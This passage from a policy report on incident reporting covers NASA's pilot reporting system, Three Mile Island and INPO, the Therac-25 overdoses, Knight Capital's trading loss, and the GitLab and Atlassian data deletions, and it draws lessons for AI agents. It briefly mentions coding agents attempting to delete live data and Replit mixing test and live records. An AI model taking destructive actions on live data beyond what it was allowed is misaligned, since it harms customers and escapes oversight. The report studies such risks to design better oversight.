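That is roughly one alert for every 280 reports over the life of the programme, compared with one for every 11 in the first quarter. The fall is not necessarily a bad sign, since several people may report the same event and many reports describe a slip that nobody else needs to fix. Reports also feed a public database, research studies and a monthly newsletter. Reynard's staff gave up trying to define a trivial report, because one that looked trivial alone could point to a real problem once similar reports arrived.

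One alert from 2023 concerned two charts, one used by pilots and the other by controllers, that showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, at a radio beacon called Gipper. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy, said it would tell the Chicago control centre, and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October. As at Dulles, a pilot and a controller could have understood the same instruction differently, but this time the people responsible for the charts learned of the problem before an accident. After another alert that year, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that crews might miss in bad weather.

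NASA also credits ASRS with considerable input into a 1981 rule that restricts cockpit conversation at critical stages of a flight. That would be a bigger achievement than a corrected chart, but it is harder to check because such rules have many contributors.

### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry had more supervision than most. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected plants and required their owners to report certain events. Federal law also required owners to carry liability insurance. These controls were already in place on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted.

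The reactor, made by Babcock & Wilcox, kept its cooling water under high pressure. A relief valve at the top of a tank called the pressurizer let out steam if the pressure rose too far, and was then supposed to close. If it stuck open, water escaped and the pressure fell. But the water level in the pressurizer could still rise, because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into it. Operators who trusted the level would conclude that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply when the reactor needed it.

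A relief valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same maker as Three Mile Island's. The operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at 9% of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences. Three Mile Island was near full power, and its operators took more than two hours to close the backup valve.

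The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that several earlier warnings had not been acted on. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had asked for clearer instructions to operators. The Commission concluded that his warning could have prevented the accident. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, but the company had not told its customers. In April 1978 an engineer at another power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority, sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar concern. The company took nine months to answer him and never passed it on to the plants.

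Three Mile Island had its own near miss a year before the 1979 accident, when a relief valve stuck open. The plant responded by fitting an indicator light, but the light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. This misled the operators during the accident.

Three Mile Island was legally required to report to the NRC, but its reports repeatedly left out information and poorly analyzed what had failed. The plant also received reports about other plants, which technical analysts without nuclear backgrounds sorted. Summaries could take months to reach the right person, and the training department gave only one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

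The regulator, the NRC, did not do much better, though it had investigated Davis-Besse itself. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Three Mile Island* (1980) that the NRC had known for some time about many of the deficiencies behind the accident but had not considered most of them important. A letter from the NRC (1980) to a member of the public mentions a review of plants' event reports from 1976 to 1978. The review is dated September 1979, six months after the accident.

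Pilots had lacked a reporting system they trusted, while nuclear plants had a compulsory system but made little use of the reports. More reports would not have helped at Three Mile Island unless somebody competent had read them and checked that the plants acted on them.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The companies that owned nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based in Atlanta, to do that in 1979. Every American company with an operating reactor joined. They had a strong common interest, since another meltdown anywhere might have led the public to demand the closure of every plant. Federal law also made all reactor owners contribute to the cost if the damage from one accident exceeded the insurance.

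INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two. The team includes engineers and managers borrowed from other plants, who watch how staff run the control room, maintain equipment and train. They judge the plant against what the best plants do, whereas an NRC inspector mainly checks whether it meets the legal minimum. INPO gives its findings to the owner in private.

INPO also took over the review of event reports, which nobody had done properly before 1979. Its staff read these reports, including those that plants must file with the NRC, and select the significant ones. They send every plant an explanation of the cause with recommendations, and the next visiting team checks whether the plant has carried them out. Under this system, Three Mile Island would have received a warning like the one from Davis-Besse with a request for action, and a team would later have checked its response.

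INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant. Its influence comes largely from the chief executives, who meet each year in a closed session and learn how the plants compare. A chief executive with a poor rating has to face colleagues whose business depends on his plant. Insurance adds a financial reason to cooperate. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the plants' owners, covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying power elsewhere during a long shutdown. It made INPO membership a condition of cover and later considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums. It could therefore rely on another body's inspections, unlike the boiler insurers.

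This pressure probably could not achieve much alone. At Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, it worked only after the regulator had stepped in. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down, which INPO had no power to do. INPO then sent the owner a damning letter about its management, and the company's president resigned in 1988.

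The usual evidence for INPO's success is the fall in unplanned automatic shutdowns, in which a reactor's protective equipment stops it without a decision by the operators. By the industry's own count, the average American reactor had about seven a year in 1980 and about two by the end of the decade. A large fall is an improvement because each shutdown stresses equipment and gives the operators a chance to make a mistake.

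INPO probably helped reduce shutdowns by circulating their causes and pressing plants to prevent them, but there are other explanations for the fall. The NRC tightened its own requirements after 1979. Groups of owners with the same make of reactor worked with manufacturers to remove faults that triggered needless shutdowns. Reactors tend to have many shutdowns in their first years, and the average falls as a fleet ages and its operators gain experience. Owners also lost a lot of money whenever a plant stopped, so they had their own reason to fix the problem.

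These causes are hard to separate because every company joined INPO at about the same time, leaving none outside it for comparison. The shutdown count also does not directly measure the danger of a meltdown. At Three Mile Island, the automatic shutdown worked within seconds, and the damage came from heat the fuel kept producing afterwards.

### Choosing who receives the reports

Aviation and nuclear power ended up with quite different reporting arrangements. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare reporting in nine American industries, including both, to see which choices might suit AI. They describe a system by seven features: its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to causing harm, whether the law requires reporting, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after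 a report arrives.

The goal of a reporting system largely determines its other features. The goal can be learning, so that others avoid the same mistake, or accountability for harm. Wei and Heim find that few systems do both, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. They suggest separate systems where a government wants both. Compulsory reports mostly concern serious harm and usually go to regulators. Voluntary reporting tends to work better when the recipient cannot punish, and Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the gold standard for such systems.

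| System | Who reports, and to whom | Why they report | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC event reports | Plant owners, to the regulator | The law requires it | Order changes, fine the owner or shut the plant |
| ASRS | Individuals, to NASA | Confidentiality, a possible waiver of penalties, and concern for safety | Alert others and publish the lesson |
| INPO | Plant owners, to a body they jointly fund | Membership, peer pressure and access to insurance | Circulate lessons, criticise in private and inform other chief executives |

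Voluntary systems matter most for near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. A law that covers only serious harm would miss nearly all of these incidents, and it would also have missed Davis-Besse and the United flight. But a voluntary system fails if companies stay out. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS for the railways, again with NASA receiving the reports, and only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective.

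Wei and Heim are unsure that ASRS would suit AI. Developers compete hard and are reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI companies. An aviation incident stays within one industry, while a general-purpose model can cause harm in many. These are good reasons to expect low participation, but a neutral recipient might still be useful to the engineers and customers who do want to report.

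In a European survey of consumers who had reported problems with products, 81% had gone to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a public authority. The Replit user who found a test sign-up among his live records also went to the company, posting on its forum. A reporting system for agents would probably need to collect what vendors hear from their customers, because few customers will think of writing to a government office.

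### What voluntary reports cannot measure

The number of reports depends on how often near misses happen and how often people report them. Suppose crews have 1,000 near misses in one year and report 10% of them, and the next year have 800 and report 15%. Reports rise from 100 to 120 while near misses fall by a fifth. Someone who has only the reports cannot tell this from a real increase in near misses.

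Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but airlines flew far less in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the fall is weak evidence about safety. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, and controllers sent 266. Pilots have more reason to report an event that might bring a penalty than one that would not, so the penalty waiver probably affects which events they report. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

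Connell, who worked on ASRS at NASA, considers it most useful for identifying threats and identifying weaknesses, two of the nine steps in a NASA procedure for assessing risk. Estimating probability is a separate step. NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable". The number can't be inferred from a falling accident rate since 1976, because the ground-warning device and the new clearance rules arrived at about the same time as ASRS.

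Rates are easier to estimate when someone can find out how many events went unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. A similar estimate seems hard to make for misunderstood clearances, which leave no physical evidence. Unreported events may be easier to count for coding agents, because their commands pass through software that can log them. A host could count how often agents tried to delete live data, including the attempts that a safeguard blocked, without waiting for a customer to complain. But the host would have little reason to publish the figures unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required it.

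## Rules for medical and trading software, 1985 to 2015

In 1985, an American hospital whose radiation machine burned a patient had no legal duty to tell the manufacturer, the government or other hospitals with the same machine. Three patients died of overdoses from that model. In 2012, an American stockbroker lost more than $460 million in one morning when its computers sent mistaken orders. The law required the firm to prevent such orders, but no outsider had checked that it could. Congress and the regulators later filled part of each gap in the rules, though it is hard to establish how many accidents this prevented.

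### The Therac-25 overdoses

A medical linear accelerator treats cancer with a beam of electrons. For a tumour near the skin, the machine spreads a weak beam over the treatment area. For a deeper one, it fires a much stronger beam at a metal target, which converts the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moves the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position, the electrons hit the patient at close to full strength.

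The state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling a machine of this kind, the Therac-25, in late 1982. It installed five in the United States and six in Canada. The fullest account of what went wrong is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' internal memos because nobody investigated the accidents officially, as Leveson later noted in *Medical Devices*.

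AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer. AECL left most of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written the program over several years, with very little documentation, and had reused routines from the older machines. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion) without justifying the figure.

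The table lists the six known overdoses. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a usual single treatment was about 200 rads.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Harm to the patient | First explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | AECL said the suspected fault was impossible |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage, before death from cancer | A faulty switch |
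| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably lower | Chronic skin ulcer, which needed surgery | "Cause unknown" |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis, and death after five months | An electrical fault |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Death after three weeks | Software |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Death in April | Software |

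At Tyler in March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the patient needed electrons, and changed the letter to "e". She had done this many times and was quick. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the program checked for changes only during the first part of that time. One part of the program therefore kept the beam settings for X-rays, while another read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The program apparently had no check that the two agreed. Programmers call this kind of error a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two tasks finishes first.

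The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units of radiation ordered. The reading was low because the beam was so intense that it had overwhelmed the dose meters. Operators often saw harmless stops like this and could resume by pressing a single key. The operator pressed it, and the patient received a second dose as he was getting up to look for help. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so she learned that something was wrong only when he pounded on the door. The display had given a trained operator false information, as the valve light had at Three Mile Island.

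The Yakima overdose of 1987 had a different cause. While an operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command during one of those passes. The Hamilton overdose may have had the same cause.

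AECL could correct each of these errors with a small change to the program. Leveson and Turner argue that the errors mattered less than the decision to let software alone keep the beam safe, and the older Therac-20 is good evidence for this. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. After hearing about Tyler, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription set off the same software error. Independent circuits on his machine then kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses.

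### What AECL told the hospitals

After the Marietta overdose, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers called back three days later to say it could not. The patient sued in November 1985, but AECL still did not investigate.

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL wrote to four American users and told them to check the turntable by eye, but did not mention that a patient had been injured. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It modified the machines and told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the staff discounted an overdose partly because of this claim.

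Yakima's staff wrote to AECL anyway. AECL replied in February 1986 that the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage and that there had "apparently been no other instances" of it. Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, recalled asking AECL a month later about other overdoses and being told that the company knew of none. An outside firm found no electrical fault, so Tyler resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later, the machine gave another patient a fatal dose.

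Hager took the machine out of service. He and the operator repeated what she had typed until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineers had failed to reproduce the error, and by the next day he could explain to them that the typing had to be fast. If he had known in March about the accidents in Marietta and Hamilton, he would probably have looked for an overdose instead of an electric shock, although he might not have found the cause in time.

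Canada's radiation regulator had correctly identified much of what was wrong in November 1985, so better communication between hospitals would not have solved everything. The regulator told AECL to make the machine end a treatment after certain malfunctions, instead of letting operators press a key to continue, and to add an independent check on the turntable. AECL reduced the number of times an operator could continue from five to three and did not add the check. The Canadian government had the legal power to enforce these demands, but AECL still had not fully met them when the Tyler accidents happened.

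In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, first heard about Tyler from the Texas health department. AECL had told users to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open, without explaining the danger. The FDA acted quickly at first. On 2 May 1986, it declared the machine defective, made AECL write to users again, and demanded a plan for permanent repairs. AECL's first plan had no proper test of the software, and the two sides were still exchanging drafts when the second Yakima overdose happened in January 1987. An AECL manager later said that the repairs planned after Tyler would have prevented it.

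The FDA could have asked hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25 in May 1986 but did so only in February 1987. Leveson and Turner consider its response impressive for an agency with little experience of such software, and they point out that a regulator has no easy choice when a dangerous machine is also saving lives. The final plan of July 1987 contained more than 20 changes, including a separate circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse and the independent turntable check that the Canadians had wanted. Users had a large part in the plan. They formed a group, compared their own modifications, and agreed on a list of repairs with AECL and the regulators at a meeting in March 1987.

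Leveson and Turner hardly mention insurance in the investigation, except to say that they expect manufacturers who follow up incidents to save on premiums. AECL did learn of injuries through lawsuits, but the parties settled the Marietta and Yakima cases out of court. In another case, the parties settled before the lawyers could question the programmer.

### The duty to report device problems

The FDA had given the Therac-25 only a light review before sale, in which AECL had to show that the machine was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Bowsher (1989), the head of Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated in his testimony *Medical Devices* that 94% of new devices between 1976 and 1986 took this route and only 6% had to prove their safety and effectiveness directly. Equivalence was a poor test for the Therac-25 because it did much the same job as its predecessors but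 relied on software for protection that they had built into hardware.

The FDA relied on reports to monitor medical devices after sale. From December 1984, manufacturers and importers had to report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Hospitals had no such duty, even though their staff were usually the first to see a problem.

The GAO surveyed hospitals about problems they had experienced in 1984 with ten types of medical device. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986), 99% of the problems never reached the FDA. Hospitals reported 51% of the problems to an outside organisation, usually the manufacturer or a distributor, and most of these reports were oral. They were less likely to report a problem if it had injured a patient. More than half of the health professionals surveyed did not know that the FDA had a reporting system. The GAO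 expected the new requirement for manufacturers to report problems to the FDA to help only slightly, because hospitals did not tell manufacturers about many of them.

Manufacturers did not always report the complaints they received. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1990), the maker of a home monitor for patients who stop breathing recorded 82 complaints between 1983 and early 1989. In 70 of the files, the stated reason for returning the monitor was a patient's death. GAO presented this as a case of serious under-reporting.

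The Safe Medical Devices Act of November 1990 extended the duty to report to hospitals, nursing homes and other places that use devices. They had to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They had to report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they did not know who had made the device. Every six months they also had to send the FDA a summary, which it could compare with the manufacturers' reports. The Therac-25 overdoses were not the main reason for the act, since the GAO's survey covered problems from the year before the first overdose.

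The table compares what auditors found before and after each duty took effect.

| Period | Who had to report | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Almost nobody, until December | The FDA did not hear about 99% of the problems in a hospital survey |
| 1985–87 | Manufacturers and importers | Reports rose from about 2,500 to 18,000 a year, but only about a quarter of the manufacturers expected to report did so in any year |
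| 1992–95 | Manufacturers, distributors, hospitals and nursing homes | Hospitals and nursing homes sent about 3,200 reports a year, against a forecast of 40,000, and were late with 40% of the required death and injury reports |
| 2007 | The same, in broad terms | Hospitals and nursing homes were late with 39% of their death and injury reports |

The figures for 1992–95 come from GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997). Manufacturers' reports almost quadrupled, from about 75,200 in the four years before the act took effect to 282,700 in the four years after. It is unclear how much of the increase the act caused, because nearly a third of the reports from 1992 to 1994 concerned silicone breast implants, and the FDA did not record which reports had started with a hospital. Manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths in 1992–95, while hospitals reported 978. Some of this difference arose because manufacturers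 had to report deaths that hospitals could judge unrelated to the device, but the FDA saw gross under-reporting or misunderstanding. In a 1993 survey of 468 facilities in three states, only 46% knew about the reporting requirement.

The FDA was partly to blame, because it did not issue final rules until December 1995. It also gave priority to reports of deaths and injuries, which left a backlog of about 48,900 malfunction reports by April 1995. GAO criticised this choice because a malfunction can warn of a future death.

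The inspector general of the federal health department found similar problems in an audit published in 2009. The figure for late reports in 2007 was nearly the same as twelve years earlier, according to HealthLeaders. The FDA rarely acted on late reports, according to Becker's Spine Review's *HHS Report Criticizes Oversight of Device Safety by FDA Device Center*. The audit did not measure how many events hospitals failed to report at all, according to Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*, so there is no later figure to compare with the 99%.

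In *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform* (2010), the lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro called the system broken and proposed that the FDA stop requiring reports of malfunctions. He had a point, because a report can't warn anyone if it goes unread for two years. But malfunction reports record near misses, and without them the FDA would learn about a fault like the Therac-25's only after it had hurt someone. The 1990 act already had this weakness, since it did not require hospitals to report malfunctions that harmed nobody.

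The act would have helped only partly in 1985. The Marietta hospital would have had to tell AECL in writing about a serious injury once it had reason to suspect the machine. AECL would then have found it harder to deny knowing about the injury, and the hospital's six-monthly summary might have alerted the FDA. But the act did not require anyone to warn Yakima or Tyler. Warnings would still have depended on AECL or the FDA recognising a pattern and telling the other users.

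### Guidance and a standard for medical software

Reporting laws work after something has gone wrong, but the FDA also began to ask more about software before sale. In 1991 it issued guidance on what its reviewers should look for in computer-controlled devices. Rules that took effect in 1997, under powers from the 1990 act, required manufacturers of most higher-risk devices to plan, review and test their designs and to keep records of that work. AECL had told the FDA in 1986 that no single test plan existed for its software, whereas the later rules required manufacturers to have evidence of planning and testing before any accident.

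The FDA issued guidance on software testing in 2002. It reported that software failures had caused 242 of the 3,140 device recalls it analysed from 1992 to 1998, or 7.7%. In 192 of those 242 cases, manufacturers had introduced the error while changing software already on sale. The FDA therefore told manufacturers to retest a program after a change, including the parts they had not meant to alter. It had made the same demand of AECL in December 1986.

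The International Electrotechnical Commission published the standard IEC 62304 in 2006. It sets out the work a manufacturer should do on medical software, from planning and design to maintenance after sale. The amount of work depends on the worst harm the software could contribute to. Class A software cannot cause injury, class B could cause a minor injury, and class C could cause death or serious injury. The program that controlled the Therac-25 would have been in class C.

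The 2006 edition required manufacturers to choose the software's class on the assumption that the software would fail. AECL had assumed that its program would almost never choose the wrong energy. The standard also let manufacturers move software to a lower class if a hardware safeguard reduced the risk, which gave them a reason to keep protections like the Therac-20's. Manufacturers also had to record and investigate problems and look for trends, which AECL had failed to do after Marietta.

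IEC 62304 covers the process of developing and maintaining medical device software, so a company can follow it and still sell a program with a serious error. The FDA recognises the standard but does not require it, and a manufacturer may declare conformity without independent certification. The standard also did not restore the older practice of using hardware to keep devices safe. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the remaining hardware backups.

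### Knight Capital's loss of 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The best source on its accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying its findings.

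Knight's SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme for small investors on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The code was to replace a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Each order carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which function SMARS used. For the new code, Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.

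Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched the old function back on, it would send orders without end.

The router ran on eight servers. A technician began installing the new code on 27 July and missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

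Before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

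Senior staff at Knight saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so Knight passed the limit before anyone could have read the screen.

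Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and Knight merged with another trading firm the following July. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors paid much more or received much less than they would have otherwise.

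### A rule without an inspection

The SEC had foreseen this kind of accident and adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. Most of its requirements applied from July 2011. A broker that sends orders directly to exchanges must have controls designed to block mistaken orders and any order that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The broker must describe the controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

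Knight had gone through most of these steps. Its compliance department reviewed the controls in 2011 and decided that they satisfied the rule. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The written description was still incomplete a year later. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that the rule required him to certify that the controls did comply. This made the certificate defective, but correct wording would not have stopped any of the orders.

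The rule did not require the SEC or anyone else outside Knight to test the firm's controls as a condition of continued trading. Steamboat inspectors after 1852 had to pressure-test every boiler, but no one tested whether Knight's router would stop when sent a burst of faulty orders.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test for real trading on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Replit later mixed test and live data in a similar way, by using one database for both. Knight changed the system concerned and added a checklist item, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only the exact problem that had already happened.

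Knight's accident was quite different from the Therac-25 overdoses. Hager at Tyler could investigate well but lacked information about other hospitals, while Knight had its own earlier loss, the 97 emails and a federal rule that described the missing control. A further duty to report incidents would probably have added little, but an outside test of the emergency stop might have revealed that Knight had none. But an inspection prevents an accident only if someone then insists on the repair, and the Canadian regulator had examined the Therac-25 and found faults before the deaths.

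Knight paid a $12 million penalty and hired an independent consultant to review its software and controls. This was the first time the SEC had enforced Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013). The accident had already cost Knight about 38 times as much, so the penalty gave it little additional reason to be careful. The order was probably more useful to other brokers, because it described specific controls, while the rule required "reasonably designed" ones. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised brokers to consider whether their own controls were good enough, including whether they had a way to halt a system that behaves abnormally.

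### Regulation SCI

In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), and most of it applied from November 2015. It replaced a voluntary programme for exchanges that dated from around 1990. The SEC had several failures in mind besides Knight's, including Nasdaq's problems on the first day of Facebook trading in May 2012.

An organisation covered by Regulation SCI must tell the SEC immediately once it has reason to believe that an important system has failed, suffered an intrusion or operated in breach of the rules. It must follow up in writing within 24 hours and later send a full report on the cause and the repair. It may report failures with little or no effect in a quarterly summary. The organisation must also test its systems, rehearse its backup arrangements with its main customers every year, and tell those affected about most of its serious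 failures. Objective, suitably experienced reviewers must examine the systems once a year, and the SEC receives their report. These reviewers may be employees, so the regulation does not guarantee an outside inspection.

Regulation SCI covers stock exchanges, clearing agencies (which complete trades after buyer and seller agree), the bodies that combine price data, and some industry regulators. It also covers off-exchange trading venues that handle enough volume. Being a broker, even a very large one, does not bring a firm under the regulation. If Knight had run a big enough trading venue, the regulation would have covered that venue but not the rest of its business, including the router that failed. In 2023 the SEC proposed adding the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

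A broker like Knight therefore remained under the Market Access Rule, which still relied on the firm to check itself. Even for an exchange, a notice sent within 24 hours comes too late to stop a failure that lasts 45 minutes. The notice can help other exchanges avoid a similar failure if the SEC passes on the lesson, but the required tests are more likely to prevent the first one.

### Evidence of fewer accidents

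The best evidence from the medical case is the record of the Therac-25 itself, which gave six known overdoses in less than twenty months. Leveson and Turner, writing in 1993, describe none after AECL added the hardware protections. With only eleven machines, this could partly be luck, but the Therac-20's blown fuses also suggest that hardware protections prevented overdoses. The credit belongs to the repairs and to the users and regulators who demanded them. The Safe Medical Devices Act came three years after the repairs, so it cannot explain the improvement.

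There is no similar evidence for the act. The FDA's database of reports cannot provide it because, like NASA's collection of pilots' reports, it misses an unknown share of events. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* makes this point about software devices. The database also does not record how often doctors use each device, as *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* notes, so nobody can use it to calculate how frequently events occur. More information did reach the FDA, as reports rose from 2,500 a year to over 70,000. But the GAO could not establish what the FDA did with it, because the FDA did not routinely record the corrective action that followed.

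Radiotherapy software also continued to cause accidents. In 2000 and 2001, 28 patients in Panama received overdoses after staff entered the shape of protective blocks in a way that an American company's planning software accepted, and the software miscalculated the dose. The hospital was outside American reporting law, so this is not a fair test of the 1990 act, but it does show that rules on software design had not removed the danger. Even a comparison between makers that did and did not follow IEC 62304 would be hard to trust, because careful makers probably adopted the standard first.

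The evidence on trading is even thinner. On 20 August 2013, a year after Knight's accident, a software error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour. The SEC fined the bank $7 million in 2015 under the same Market Access Rule. One accident does not prove that the rule failed, since brokers may have blocked many others that never became public. But there is no public count of blocked orders from before and after 2011, and the notices that exchanges send under Regulation SCI are confidential. Outside researchers therefore see mainly the failures that were too large to hide, though the SEC could use the notices to work out whether failures have become rarer.

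## Cyber insurance and data-loss notification, 2017 to 2024

From late 2015, American stock exchanges had to report serious computer failures to the SEC, but an American software company that accidentally deleted its customers' data usually had no authority it was required to notify. Two well-documented accidental deletions, at GitLab in 2017 and Atlassian in 2022, involved no AI agent. Between 2017 and 2022, criminal attacks cost insurers so much that they began to require security measures they had rarely insisted on before. During the same period, the EU began to require reports of accidental data loss as well as theft.

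### The GitLab and Atlassian deletions

GitLab runs a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. On the evening of 31 January 2017, its engineers were repairing the standby copy of its main database, which had fallen behind under heavy load. The repair needed an empty directory on the standby server, but one engineer mistakenly deleted the directory on the live server and stopped the command a second or two later. GitLab (2017) reported in its first account that only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained.

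GitLab had several ways to recover the data, but almost all of them failed. Its engineers had just wiped the standby copy. A daily backup had been failing because the backup program was too old for the database, and the receiving mail server had rejected the emails reporting the errors. GitLab had not switched on its host's disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed the other methods were enough. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for them.

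GitLab recovered most of the data from a test copy that an engineer had made about six hours before the deletion, for an unrelated experiment. The scheduled test copy was almost 24 hours old. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test servers had cheap, slow disks. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code itself survived because GitLab stored it elsewhere.

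Atlassian sells Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. On 5 April 2022 it tried to remove an old app from some customers' sites. The team that requested the deletion supplied identifiers for the entire sites instead of for the app. The deletion software accepted either kind without warning. Reviewers had checked how the script worked but not the list of identifiers. A first run on 30 sites had gone well because its list was correct. In 23 minutes the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

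Atlassian's monitoring did not detect the deletions because the script used a normal deletion procedure. The first sign was a customer's support request, eight minutes after the script started.

Unlike GitLab, Atlassian (2022) had working backups. But it had prepared only to restore a single site, or to restore all its customers to a new environment, and had no quick way to put hundreds of sites back into databases that other customers were still using. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch, and would have taken three weeks to restore every site. A second method reused the deleted sites' old identifiers, which cut the work to about 30 steps and 12 hours per site. The first customers got their sites back on 8 April and the last on 18 April. Atlassian reported that no customer ultimately lost more than five minutes of data, although it had initially restored some databases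 for 57 customers to an earlier point and had to recover the missing data afterwards.

### Voluntary post-mortems

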